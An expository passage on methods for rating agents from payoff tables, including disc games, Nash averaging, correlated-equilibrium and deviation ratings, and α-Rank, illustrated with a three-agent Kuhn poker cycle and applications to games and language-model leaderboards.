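A disc game represents each agent as a point in the plane, and whether it is a ranking or a cycle depends on where the origin lies relative to those points. Agent *i* beats agent *j* when *j* lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from *i*. If all the points lie on one side of a line through the origin, their angles put them in order and the game is transitive. If the points surround the origin, each agent beats the next one counterclockwise, so a cycle runs through every agent. Bertrand and colleagues prove that every disc game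 is either transitive or cyclic, apart from borderline cases where the origin lies on the edge of the points' convex hull.

One disc is always enough to represent the results among three agents. With Tight at (1, 3), Bluffer at (1, 0) and Caller at (−1, −1), the formula $u_i v_j - v_i u_j$ gives their results exactly. For Bluffer against Tight, it gives 1 × 3 − 0 × 1 = 3. The origin lies inside the triangle, because the average of one copy of Tight, two of Bluffer and three of Caller is (0, 0). The disc is therefore cyclic and does not rank the agents, while the Hodge ratings of the same table put Bluffer first.

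A bigger table may need several discs, but at most one of them can be transitive. In a transitive disc, we can rotate the axes until every agent's *v* is positive. If two discs were transitive, we could do this to both, then multiply each agent's two *v* values and add up the products to get a positive number. But this sum must be zero, because the discs of the Schur decomposition are orthogonal to one another. All remaining discs must therefore be cyclic, so Bertrand and colleagues call a game transitive if its strongest disc is transitive.

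When it is, its two numbers have a natural reading. With every *v* positive, the log-odds become

$$u_i v_j - v_i u_j = v_i v_j\left(\frac{u_i}{v_i} - \frac{u_j}{v_j}\right).$$

The ratio $u_i/v_i$ is the agent's strength, and the stronger agent is always the favourite. The number $v_i$ is the agent's consistency, and a higher value scales up the favourite's advantage. A consistent agent reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. When Bertrand and colleagues update the numbers game by game, an upset lowers both players' consistency.

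For the trio with win rates of 55%, 55% and 95%, this correctly gives player 1 the greatest strength. Player 2's consistency is more than fourteen times player 1's in any coordinates that keep every *v* positive.

### Predicting results the models have not seen

Bertrand and colleagues also hid 20% of the entries in each payoff table, fitted the models to the rest and measured the mean squared error on the hidden win rates. The Go comparison did not include such a test. They made their artificial tables by mixing the log-odds of a pure Elo game with those of a cyclic disc game.

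| Table | Elo | One disc | Two discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Elo game | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Half and half | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.0025 |
| Pure disc game | 0.079 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |

A single disc hardly improves on Elo in the mixed game because it has to represent both the ranking and the cycle. With two discs, one can represent the ranking and the other the cycle.

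Their version of mElo did no better than one disc on the mixture, with an error of 0.035. This is odd because the mixture adds ratings and one cycle in log-odds, which is exactly what the mElo formula describes. The likely reason is that they fitted mElo to win rates instead of log-odds. Their mElo even had an error of 0.0027 on the pure Elo game, which the original formula fits perfectly. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the disc rating improves on Elo than that it improves on mElo.

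The researchers then tested the disc rating on payoff tables of computer players from Czarnecki and colleagues. Averaged over all the games, it predicted results better than mElo with fewer numbers per agent. Its advantage over Elo was largest in Blotto and Kuhn poker, the games they expected to be most cyclic. On tables of pure noise, using more numbers per agent only made the models overfit. More numbers did not help in Connect Four or a small version of Quoridor either, and the researchers could not explain why.

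Professional StarCraft II matches were harder to model because most pairs of players have never met, and the win rates of those who have are noisy. The disc rating overfitted these data until Bertrand and colleagues added a penalty that pulls every player's consistency towards 1, which brings the model closer to Elo. With the penalty, it could beat Elo, but by less than on the complete tables of computer players.

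### How cyclic real games are

Bertrand and colleagues also fitted one disc to human results to see whether it was transitive. They had 4.7 million chess games by strong players on Lichess and 1.7 million StarCraft games. The chess disc was fully transitive when they used only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. The StarCraft disc was less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. StarCraft players cannot see the whole map, so the difference fits the idea that hidden information encourages cycles. But StarCraft also differs from chess in having three playable races, which Bertrand and colleagues pooled.

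In Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top hypothesis, all possible ways of playing a game, from deliberate losing to perfect play, form a shape like a spinning top. Its height represents skill, and its width at each height represents the amount of cycling among policies of that skill. They expect games that people enjoy to have this shape because practice has to improve results, which requires a strong transitive element, and players of similar skill need different styles that counter one another. The shape narrows at the highest level, where style matters less, and at the bottom, because few policies lose to everything.

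Czarnecki and colleagues' theorem about long cycles covers the wide middle. Suppose each player can send *n* bits of information through its moves before the result becomes unavoidable. Then for any pattern of wins and losses among 2<sup>*n*</sup> agents, the game contains policies that produce it. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 agents. A ten-minute game of StarCraft allows at least 36,000 bits, because players can signal with tiny movements. The theorem proves that a great many cycles exist, but not that they thin out towards the top. The evidence for that comes from samples of agents.

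"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measures the width at each height by grouping agents into clusters. It computes a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, choosing the one that spreads its weight most evenly if there are several. The agents used in that equilibrium form the first cluster, and the process repeats with the remaining agents. A cluster's position represents skill and its size represents cycling. The paper proves that a player choosing from an earlier cluster can always at least break even against a player choosing from a later one. Tight, Bluffer and Caller form a single cluster when scored by chips, but when scored by hands won, Bluffer and Caller form the first cluster and Tight the second.

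"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" uses evidence from nine games, eight of which are board games without hidden information, such as Hex and Go on tiny boards. The agents are standard search programs that differ in how far they look ahead and in the random seed that settles their arbitrary moves, along with agents that try to lose. This choice of agents may have contributed to the spinning-top shape in the results, because agents that search deeper make fewer arbitrary moves and so differ less from one another.

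The ninth game, StarCraft II, is the only one with hidden information, and its evidence is the least controlled. The 900 agents came from the training league of DeepMind's AlphaStar program, where new agents learned to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow bottom of the spinning top consists of early agents that all the others had trained to beat. They think the shape reflects AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

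Kuhn poker does not fit the hypothesis. Czarnecki and colleagues tabulated 64 deterministic policies and found a shape like Blotto's, where clusters keep growing as skill rises. They estimated each entry from only 100 simulated deals per seating, so the standard error is about a tenth of a chip, more than Caller's edge over Bluffer. Noise alone can enlarge clusters, as their own experiments with noisy Elo games show. Still, the direction of the result is expected from the rules of the game, since every deterministic Kuhn policy loses to another and their table contains no randomised ones.

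### Newer models and the missing order

Recent models are designed to predict better from sparse data. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) limits the total strength of all the discs together instead of fixing their number in advance, which lets many weak patterns contribute a little. Its StarCraft II data covered 1,958 players, and only 1.9% of the possible pairs had met. The model predicted 76.6% of the held-out matches correctly, compared with 71.3% for the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical form of Elo. In men's professional tennis, Bradley–Terry was slightly ahead, with 65.8% against 65.2%.

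The StarCraft result seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that single-number ratings predict human games best in the StarCraft dataset and most others. The difference may arise because Tang and colleagues' models had to learn as the games came in, whereas Lee and Chen's model ignores when games were played.

Lee and Chen estimate that 70% of StarCraft trios violate stochastic transitivity, the condition that if *j* ranks above *k*, everyone does at least as well against *k* as against *j*. That 70% can include trios without a cycle, which violate the condition when the best player's margin over the worst is not the largest of the three. In a table of independent random numbers, 75% of trios would violate it. The estimate is surprisingly high for a game in which a single rating predicts 71% of matches, and it depends heavily on the model's predictions for players who never met.

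A developer cannot decide which agent to keep from better predictions alone. Lee and Chen state that their model defines no overall ranking. They instead offer an average score within a set of players the evaluator chooses, so the score again depends on the pool. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, report the hierarchy and the cycles separately, each with its uncertainty, and relate them to known traits of the competitors. They warn that a single score mixes the two and biases the ranking. They apply their model to dominance contests between animals.

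Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, accept that a cyclic table has no true order and compute the list that contradicts it least. They score each list by the total margin of the results that agree with it, minus the total margin of those that contradict it. If the margins are log-odds, the list with the highest score is also the most likely one. Finding that list is NP-hard in general, but little more than sorting is needed when one disc describes the table exactly, with each agent as a point in the plane. They add one extra point that makes all the points sum to zero, sort the points by angle around the origin, and start the list just after the extra point. This works because the points, treated as vectors and laid end to end, form a closed polygon whose area is half the list's score, and sorting by angle makes that area as large as possible.

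For the Kuhn agents, the extra point is (−1, −2), which falls between Caller and Bluffer, so the list is Bluffer, Tight, Caller, with a total of 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The next-best list is Caller, Bluffer, Tight, with a total of 2. The best list contradicts only Caller's win over Bluffer, the narrowest of the three results.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on language models judged by other language models, in groups of seven models and five questions. Cycles appeared in 1,249 of the 3,600 groups (35%), but only 103 of those groups still had one when the researchers kept just the strongest disc. With so few questions, many of the cycles were probably noise. In the groups with cycles, the method's lists fell short of the best possible total by 44% less than lists by average margin did. In the groups without cycles, counting opponents beaten did better. The method also needs a result for every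 pair, so it does not apply directly to a pool where many agents have never met.

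## Rating agents by an equilibrium of the payoff table

Any ordering of Tight, Bluffer and Caller contradicts at least one of their results, and Bluffer has the best average only when all three opponents count equally. Balduzzi and colleagues also average results, but they take the weights from a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, a method they call Nash averaging. An agent that no sensible player would choose gets no weight, so adding a hundred copies of it to the pool changes no agent's rating.

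### Nash averaging

Two players each choose a mixture of agents, with probabilities $p_i$ for the first player and $q_j$ for the second. Let $A_{ij}$ be an antisymmetric payoff table, such as chips per hand in Kuhn poker or the log-odds of winning, which Balduzzi and colleagues use. The first player wins $\sum_{i,j} p_i A_{ij} q_j$ on average. Both players choose from the same table, so neither has an advantage and the value of the game is zero. A mixture $p^*$ is an equilibrium exactly when no agent in the pool beats it on average. An agent's rating is its average result against that mixture:

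$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j.$$

No rating can be above zero, and the mixture breaks even against itself, so every agent with positive weight in the mixture has a rating of exactly zero.

When a table has several equilibria, Balduzzi and colleagues use the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which spreads the weight as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. They prove that this equilibrium is unique. A linear program finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game quickly, even when the table is large.

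For the Kuhn agents, each of the three must break even against the mixture. In twelfths of a chip, with weights *t*, *b* and *c* for Tight, Bluffer and Caller, this means

$$-3b+2c=0, \qquad 3t-c=0, \qquad -2t+b=0.$$

The solution is 1/6 for Tight, 1/3 for Bluffer and 1/2 for Caller, and all three agents have a rating of zero.

In any three-agent cycle, an agent's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the weights don't rank the agents by skill. Caller gets half the weight because Bluffer beats Tight by the largest margin in the table, although Caller's mean winnings are no better than Tight's.

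If a second Caller joins the pool, each copy gets a weight of 1/4, the other weights stay the same, and every rating is still zero. Tight came first by mean winnings in a pool with four Callers, but with Nash averaging it stays level with the others.

Adding an agent that isn't a copy of an existing one can change all the weights. Suppose a fourth agent, Gambler, bluffs with a J like Bluffer and calls with a Q like Caller. It wins 1/12 of a chip per hand from Tight and 4/12 from Bluffer, and loses 3/12 to Caller. The highest-entropy equilibrium now gives 1/3 each to Tight and Caller and 1/6 each to Bluffer and Gambler. Tight's weight has doubled and Bluffer's has halved, yet all four ratings are zero. In both pools, the mixture bluffs with a J one time in three and calls with a Q half the time. In the second seat, Kuhn's equilibrium policy calls with a Q only one time in three, so an agent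 from outside the pool could still beat the mixture. The mixture's exploitability is the most such an agent could win per hand on average.

Tasks can also take the place of opponents. When Balduzzi and colleagues rated 20 agents against 54 Atari games, human players tied for first with the best programs.

### Copies, noise and sudden jumps

Balduzzi and colleagues prove three properties of their method. The first is invariance, which means that copying an agent splits its weight evenly between the copies and changes nothing else. The second is a form of continuity. If no entry in an estimated table is wrong by more than ε, an equilibrium of that table loses at most ε to any agent in the true table. The third is that the result is easy to interpret at two extremes. If the table is purely cyclic, with every Hodge rating equal to zero, all agents have equal weight and a rating of zero. If it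 is purely transitive, the top agent takes all the weight, or shares it equally with any agents tied for first, and every other agent's rating is its distance below the top agent's.

The invariance result also requires the table to have only one equilibrium. The result fails in Kuhn poker scored by hands won, where Bluffer beats Tight with odds of two to one (a log-odds of 0.69) and the other two pairings are even. Any mixture of Bluffer and Caller is then an equilibrium. The highest-entropy one gives each of them half the weight, which puts Tight's rating at −0.35. With a second Caller in the pool, the highest-entropy mixture gives a third to each of Bluffer and the two Callers, and Tight's rating rises to −0.23. The published proof shows that the equilibria of the two tables correspond, but the copies add entropy to the mixtures that use Caller more. Exact ties like these are rare in tables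 estimated from games, so the problem mostly affects small games with exact payoffs.

The continuity result covers only the mixture's losses. The ratings and the weights can still jump, as Balduzzi and colleagues show by adding a growing transitive part to a rock-paper-scissors table:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&-1\\-1&0&1\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}+\varepsilon\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\-1&0&1\\-2&-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

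Agent 1 loses only to agent 3, by 1 − 2ε. When ε is at most 1/2, the weights are (1 + ε)/3, (1 − 2ε)/3 and (1 + ε)/3, and all three ratings are zero. Once ε passes 1/2, agent 1 beats both others, so its weight jumps from 1/2 to 1 and agent 2's rating drops from 0 to −1.5.

Luck in the cards can cause the same jump. Bluffer finishes ahead of Caller in more than a quarter of their 100-hand matches. If an evaluator uses such a match and the other two results keep their signs, the equilibrium puts all its weight on Bluffer, and Tight drops from a tie for first to a rating of about −0.25. The theorem still holds, because the all-Bluffer mixture's true loss to Caller is only 1/12 of a chip per hand, but the lower rating could lead a developer to discard Tight.

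Penalizing concentrated weight removes the jumps. In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) subtract a strongly convex function of a player's own mixture from that player's payoff, commonly $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i p_i^2$ plus a term for the cost of running each agent. The equilibrium is then unique, and it moves by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the table. They estimate a separate table for each context, such as a prompt, a task or a group of users, and call the agents with positive equilibrium weight the winners in that context.

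The smoothing makes the rating less clone-invariant, because splitting weight between copies lowers the quadratic penalty. With λ at 1/12 of a chip in the Kuhn table, adding a second Caller raises Tight's weight from 15% to 18% and lowers Bluffer's from 38% to 34%. Balduzzi and colleagues noted the same drawback in an older smoothing method.

### Why other games are harder

Nash averaging relies on the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games being easy to compute and equally safe to play. Neither property holds with three players or with payoffs that don't sum to zero. Chen, Deng and Teng (2009), cited by Marris, Liu and colleagues, showed that even for two players no algorithm can approximate a Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the accuracy, unless every problem in the class PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Computer scientists generally doubt that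 this is the case.

Having several equilibria is a problem even in tiny games. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium and so is everyone driving on the right, and we can learn little about one from a rating computed from the other. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) uses the game of Chicken to show how clones make this worse. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither swerves, both get −12.

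Chicken has three Nash equilibria. Two are lopsided, with one driver swerving and the other going straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and either choice earns −1/12 on average. This symmetric equilibrium has the highest entropy, so a maximum-entropy rule selects it and rates the two choices equally. If each driver gets a second, identical way of going straight, the driver who goes straight in a lopsided equilibrium can split the probability evenly between the two copies. This raises the total entropy to 0.693, compared with 0.689 for the symmetric equilibrium. The rule therefore switches to a lopsided equilibrium, where swerving is worth −1 and going straight −12 to one driver, and 0 and +1 to the other.

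### Correlated equilibria

A traffic light solves the drivers' problem better than any of these equilibria. Suppose it shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. The driver who sees green goes straight, the driver who sees red swerves, and both have an average payoff of 0.

This is a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a complete line-up of choices from a distribution σ that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only that player's part. Nobody can gain by doing something else after hearing it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player has to decide before the draw whether to follow the mediator, and nobody can gain by committing to one fixed choice instead. If $G_p$ is player *p*'s payoff, the gain from committing to a fixed choice *x* is the average payoff of always playing *x*, minus the average payoff of following the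 mediator:

$$g_p(x)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,G_p(x,a_{-p})\;-\;\sum_a \sigma(a)\,G_p(a),$$

and σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no such gain is positive. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent. Dropping independence makes the conditions linear in σ, so the equilibria form a convex set, and an evaluator can search it efficiently.

Marris, Lanctot and colleagues use such a distribution to rate agents in games with any number of players. An agent's payoff rating is its average payoff in the line-ups that include it:

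$$r_p(a_p)=\sum_{a_{-p}} G_p(a_p,a_{-p})\,\sigma(a_{-p}\mid a_p).$$

They recommend a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the gains from deviating are as far below zero as possible, and then relax that condition slightly so that every line-up has some probability. Without the relaxation, agents that never appear in the mixture have no rating. Among the remaining distributions, they choose the one with the highest entropy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoff rating computed from the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium equals the Nash average. For Chicken, they recommend the traffic light distribution, which rates going straight +1 and swerving −1.

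Ratings based on correlated equilibria can still change when copies of an agent are added. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues suggest deleting duplicates before computing the ratings or, when payoffs are noisy, giving less weight to similar agents.

### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues solve the clone problem in *Deviation Ratings* by not choosing an equilibrium at all. Many coarse correlated equilibria can produce the same gains from deviating, so they choose the gains and use them as the ratings. The algorithm works as follows:

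1. Find the distribution σ that makes the largest gain from deviating, over all players and all their choices, as small as possible.
2. Fix the gains that cannot go below this maximum, and record them as the ratings of those choices.
3. Repeat for the remaining choices, keeping the recorded gains fixed, until every choice has a rating.

Each round solves a linear program, and the number of rounds is at most the total number of choices. The running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players.

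In Chicken the first round again leads to the traffic light. A driver who ignores it and always swerves gives up 0.5 on average, and one who always goes straight gives up 5.5. The deviation ratings are −0.5 for swerving and −5.5 for going straight, which reverses the order under payoff ratings, although both methods use the same distribution. Going straight does well when the light is green but very badly as a fixed policy, and its performance as a fixed policy seems more relevant for a trained agent whose policy will not change.

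Marris, Liu and colleagues prove that deviation ratings always exist, are unique and never exceed zero. An agent that does at least as well as another against every line-up of opponents never has a lower rating. Ratings stay the same if a player's payoffs include a bonus that depends only on what the others choose. Adding a copy of an agent doesn't change any existing rating, and the copy has the same rating as the original. More generally, if an agent plays a random mixture of existing agents, its rating is the average of theirs, weighted by how often it plays each one.

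Adding a copy of an agent leaves the smallest achievable gains unchanged. The copy adds a condition identical to an existing one, and line-ups that differ from existing ones only in which copy plays. Neither changes the set of gains that some distribution can produce.

When the Kuhn agents are scored by chips, all three deviation ratings are zero, as with Nash averaging. When they are scored by hands won, in log-odds, Tight's rating is −0.69 however many Callers are in the pool. The algorithm minimizes Tight's gain by using the equilibrium made up entirely of Bluffer, Tight's worst opponent. Marris, Liu and colleagues present Nash averaging as a special case of their method, up to a constant. That is true when the equilibrium is unique, but here it is not, and Nash averaging gave Tight −0.35.

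The researchers also tested deviation ratings as a way to select policies in two games with hidden information: three-player Kuhn poker, and Sheriff, a general-sum negotiation game involving bribes. Each player started with eight random policies. In every round the researchers rated the policies, discarded the bottom quarter and replaced them with new random ones. They then measured how far the population was from an equilibrium of the full game. Selecting by deviation rating reduced this distance in both games, while selecting by average payoff reduced it only in Kuhn poker. Random replacement is a crude way to improve policies, so the result is better evidence of how well the ratings filter policies than of how well they would guide a real training run.

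### A clone-proof way to choose a Nash equilibrium

Liu and colleagues keep the Nash equilibrium and change the entropy. Ordinary entropy is highest when all options are equally likely, so if option B has an identical copy, the two copies together get two thirds of the probability and A gets one third. Their replacement, affinity entropy, uses a table *K* of similarities between options, with 1 for copies. It is

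$$H(x)=\frac{1}{k}\left[1-\sum_i (Ux)_i^{\,k+1}\right], \qquad 0<k\le 1,$$

where *U* is *K* with each column rescaled so that the (*k* + 1)th powers of its entries add up to one. With *k* = 1, one option A and two copies of B, the formula reduces to $1-x_A^2-(x_{B1}+x_{B2})^2$. This is highest when A has probability 1/2 and the copies of B share the other half in any proportion. Liu and colleagues prove the general version: the maximum gives every group of copies the same total and has the same value as in the game without copies.

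They then look for an equilibrium by starting with players who choose almost at random and gradually making them more responsive to payoffs. Affinity entropy sets the starting point, so copies no longer bias it. In Chicken with the extra copy, the method still finds the symmetric equilibrium and rates both choices zero. Deviation ratings, which also ignore copies, put swerving well ahead in the same game.

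Liu and colleagues apply their method to chatbots by treating the comparison as a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The king earns the margin by which a judge prefers its model's answer. The rebel earns the negative of that margin, minus a penalty if it chooses the same model as the king. The prompt player earns the size of the margin, whichever model wins. A model's rating is how much the king would gain by switching to it while the other players kept to the equilibrium.

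They compared 17 language models on 500 prompts, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. To bias the comparison, they added up to 500 redundant prompts chosen to make Gemini 1.5 Pro look bad. It had fallen well down the Elo ranking after 250 of them, but it stayed first in both equilibrium rankings. When they instead added up to 1,000 near-copies with slightly different payoffs, the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually. They acknowledge that using Gemini as the judge makes its first place doubtful, but this matters less for testing whether extra prompts move the ranking.

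In the same game, Liu and colleagues found 128 mixed equilibria, each with its own set of model ratings. Their method selected the least risky one, meaning that players lost least when they failed to coordinate on the same equilibrium. That is a sensible criterion, but a different one could produce a different ranking.

They also simulated developers who release a new model only if it will top the ranking. With Elo, successive models specialised in whichever skill the initial prompts tested most, whereas with equilibrium ratings they improved across the range of skills. The simulation treats skills as numbers that developers can raise independently, which real training does not allow.

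### Ties, missing opponents and worst cases

For a developer who has to keep one agent, the most obvious drawback is that all agents in the equilibrium get the same rating, even when they differ greatly in quality. If Kuhn's equilibrium policy joins Tight, Bluffer and Caller in the Kuhn pool, it gets 27% of the weight and, like the other three, a rating of zero. Yet no agent can beat it on average, while each of the others loses to a member of the pool.

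Marris, Liu and colleagues face the same problem in a general-sum version of rock-paper-scissors. They add an option that plays the equilibrium mixture, and say that it should arguably rank highest because it is the only one nobody can exploit. Their method rates it the same as rock, paper and scissors. They defend such ties by arguing that no member of a cycle is better than another without further assumptions. This is reasonable for rock, paper and scissors, but less so for the added option, because nobody can exploit it.

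Noise can create ties too. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues rated football clubs by their results in the 2018/19 Premier League season. Manchester City, the champions, drew with Leicester and Crystal Palace, which were in a cycle with Chelsea, and all four clubs got the same top rating. Each pair of clubs met only twice, so a lucky draw could lift a mid-table club to the top.

Nash averaging can fail to separate agents lower in the ranking because it counts only results against opponents in the equilibrium. In the transitive trio with win rates of 55%, 55% and 95%, it correctly ranks player 1 first, where Elo put player 2 first. But player 1 has all the equilibrium weight, so players 2 and 3 both get a rating of −0.20, even though player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time.

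A clone-invariant rating still depends on which agents are in the pool. Without Tight, Caller beats Bluffer and has the highest rating. When Tight joins, the cycle returns and Bluffer's rating equals Caller's. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse pool, and warn that the method cannot detect a difference between agents unless it affects their results against some opponent in the pool. Two agents with identical rows in the payoff table may still have different policies. Kuhn's first-seat equilibrium policies with γ = 0 and γ = 1 both break even against Tight, Bluffer and Caller, but only the second always bets a K, so it would win more from an opponent that foolishly calls with a J.

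The equilibrium also assumes opponents who choose well, but many evaluators care about performance against opponents who don't. In the 2007 poker competition, the equilibrium would have put all its weight on Bluffbot, the unbeaten program. SlideRule would have received a negative rating because it lost to Bluffbot, even though its average winnings were much higher than Bluffbot's. Someone choosing a program to play against weak opponents would want SlideRule.

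When tasks are the opponents, a worst-case view rates agents mainly on the tasks they find hardest, which may not be the most useful. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) keeps this adversarial choice of tasks but uses rankings instead of scores. Marris, Liu and colleagues instead add a second agent and reward the task player for the gap between the two, so the task player gains nothing by choosing a task that defeats both equally. On the language-model benchmark LiveBench, this produced a four-way tie for first among models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each strong on a different kind of task. A user who needs only one of those kinds would do better to look at the scores for it.

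## Ranking agents by the response graph

An equilibrium rating describes players who settle on a mixture of agents, but learners often don't. Suppose everyone in a group of poker players uses Tight. Someone tries Bluffer and wins more, so the others copy it. Caller then beats Bluffer and Tight beats Caller, so the group returns to Tight. α-Rank, a method by Omidshafiei and colleagues, models this kind of copying and scores each agent by the share of time the group spends using it.

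### The response graph and its sinks

Each node of the response graph is a line-up of agents, one for each player. An arrow runs from one line-up to another if they differ in a single player's agent and the change does not lower that player's payoff. If the payoff stays the same, arrows run both ways. The graph shows whether a change raises a player's payoff, but not by how much. Later papers call it the preference graph.

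A sink component is a set of line-ups that can all reach one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves. Players who change agents only when it doesn't hurt them eventually enter a sink component and stay there. If the sink contains just one line-up, nobody can gain by changing agents, so it is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. Every finite game has at least one sink component, though many have no such equilibrium.

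When two players each choose one of the three Kuhn agents, there are nine line-ups. From Bluffer against Tight, the second player does best to switch to Caller, then the first player to Tight, then the second to Bluffer, and after six such switches they are back where they started. Arrows also lead into and out of the three line-ups in which both players use the same agent, so all nine line-ups form a single sink.

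A Markov–Conley chain is a random walk on a sink component. At each step the walk may stay where it is. Otherwise it follows one of the arrows, with equal probability for every change that raises a payoff and a smaller, equal probability for every change that leaves the payoff the same. Omidshafiei and colleagues designed these chains as a computable stand-in for the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which an agent's share of the population grows when it earns more than average. For a single population with shares $x_i$ and payoff table $A$, the equation is

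$$\dot x_i = x_i\left((Ax)_i - x^\top A x\right).$$

The paths of this equation can be chaotic, and the regions where they end up are hard to locate. Charles Conley proved that every such system eventually moves into regions to which it can keep returning, if we allow arbitrarily small disturbances. Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that each stable region of this kind contains at least one Markov–Conley chain.

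### How α-Rank computes a score

A game can have several sinks, just as driving on the left and driving on the right are both stable conventions. A random walk that never makes a losing change cannot leave a sink once it reaches one, so it cannot be used to compare them. α-Rank solves this by allowing losing changes with a small probability.

The model has one population of *m* individuals for each player, and at the start everyone in a population uses the same agent. Now and then one individual, the mutant, switches to another agent at random. Such mutations are so rare that the new agent either takes over the population or disappears before the next mutation anywhere. An individual using agent τ compares itself with a random member of its population, who uses σ, and copies that member with probability

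$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(f_\tau-f_\sigma)}},$$

where *f* is an agent's payoff against the agents that the other populations currently use. The number α sets the strength of selection. At α = 0 copying is a coin flip, and at large α individuals almost always copy the better agent and almost never the worse one.

Let Δ be the mutant's payoff minus that of the agent it is trying to replace. Whenever the number of mutants changes, the odds of a fall against a rise are $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$ to 1, however many mutants there are. The number of mutants is therefore like the fortune of a gambler who bets one chip at a time at fixed odds, starts with one chip and stops at zero or *m*. The probability of reaching *m*, the fixation probability, is

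$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

or $1/m$ if Δ is zero. The ranking then takes four steps:

1. Fill in the payoff table for every line-up.
2. For every line-up and every change by one player, compute ρ and divide it by the number of possible changes. These numbers form a transition matrix $C$, and the diagonal holds the probability that nothing changes.
3. Find the stationary distribution π, which satisfies $\pi C = \pi$. It gives the long-run share of time that the populations spend in each line-up. It is unique because every fixation probability is positive, so the populations can get from any line-up to any other.
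4. Rank the line-ups by their share, and repeat with larger values of α until the order stops changing.

In a two-player game with interchangeable seats, the method needs only one population and ranks agents instead of line-ups. The payoff difference Δ is then the mutant's payoff against the established agent minus the established agent's payoff against the mutant.

As α grows towards infinity, the probability that a mutant takes over approaches 1 if it earns more than the population it enters and 0 if it earns less. If it earns the same, the probability is $1/m$. Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that the model becomes the Markov–Conley chain in this limit.

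### The Kuhn players

In a zero-sum game, Δ is twice the mutant's winnings. A Bluffer among Tights therefore has an advantage of 1/2 chip, a Tight among Callers 1/3 and a Caller among Bluffers 1/6. With 50 individuals and α = 1, a Bluffer takes over a population of Tights 39% of the time. A lone Tight takes over a population of Bluffers about once in a hundred billion attempts. The single-population model gives these long-run shares:

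| α | Tight | Bluffer | Caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32.3% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.1 | 23.1% | 47.5% | 29.4% |
| 1 | 20.2% | 51.8% | 28.0% |
| 10 | 30.7% | 37.6% | 31.6% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With strong selection, the population switches as soon as a mutant appears that beats its current agent. Each of the three agents loses to exactly one other, and the mutant that beats it is equally likely to appear in each case. The population therefore spends a third of its time with each agent.

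Bluffer ranks first under weak selection. When αΔ is small but the population is so large that *m*αΔ is not, the fixation probability of a better mutant is close to αΔ, so the time the population stays with an agent is inversely proportional to the margin by which that agent loses to the one that beats it. Tight loses by 3/12 of a chip, Caller by 2/12 and Bluffer by 1/12. The times are therefore in the ratio 1/3 to 1/2 to 1, which gives Tight 2/11 of the total, Caller 3/11 and Bluffer 6/11. The equilibrium weights for the same table rank Caller first, with 1/2.

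So the evaluator's choice of α decides whether Bluffer is clearly first or tied with the others. Rescaling the payoffs has the same effect as changing α, so an evaluator who counts in twelfths of a chip needs an α twelve times smaller to get the same shares. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend increasing α until the ranking settles, which here produces a three-way tie. They found the same pattern in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. In equilibrium, the three moves have probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, while α-Rank gives each a third.

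When we score Kuhn poker by hands won, Bluffer still has an edge over Tight, but the other pairs are evenly matched. At infinite α, the population switches from Tight to Bluffer as soon as a Bluffer appears, but it moves between evenly matched agents only by chance. A large population therefore spends about 2/3 of its time at Bluffer, 1/3 at Caller and almost none at Tight.

α-Rank can also separate agents that an equilibrium rates the same. When Gambler, the agent that both bluffs with a J and calls with a Q, joins the three others, all four have an equilibrium rating of zero. At infinite α the shares are 40% for Caller, 30% for Gambler, 20% for Tight and 10% for Bluffer. Caller and Gambler each lose to only one member of the pool, while Tight and Bluffer each lose to two.

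α-Rank doesn't single out a policy that no opponent can beat, however. Kuhn's equilibrium policy breaks even against Tight, Bluffer and Caller, so it replaces them and gives way to them only by luck. If it joins those three, its share is exactly 25% at every α. At infinite α that is a four-way tie, and with weak selection in a large population it is second to Bluffer, which has 41%.

### Tests on trained agents

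Omidshafiei and colleagues tried α-Rank on payoff tables from Go, chess, simulated soccer and poker. In Go they used seven versions of AlphaGo. The version that combined playouts with both networks scored 1.0, and the rest scored zero. The earlier cycle among Go programs did not arise because Zen was not in the pool.

For chess they took 56 snapshots of DeepMind's AlphaZero program at different stages of training. The top scores went to snapshots from late in training, but not in order:

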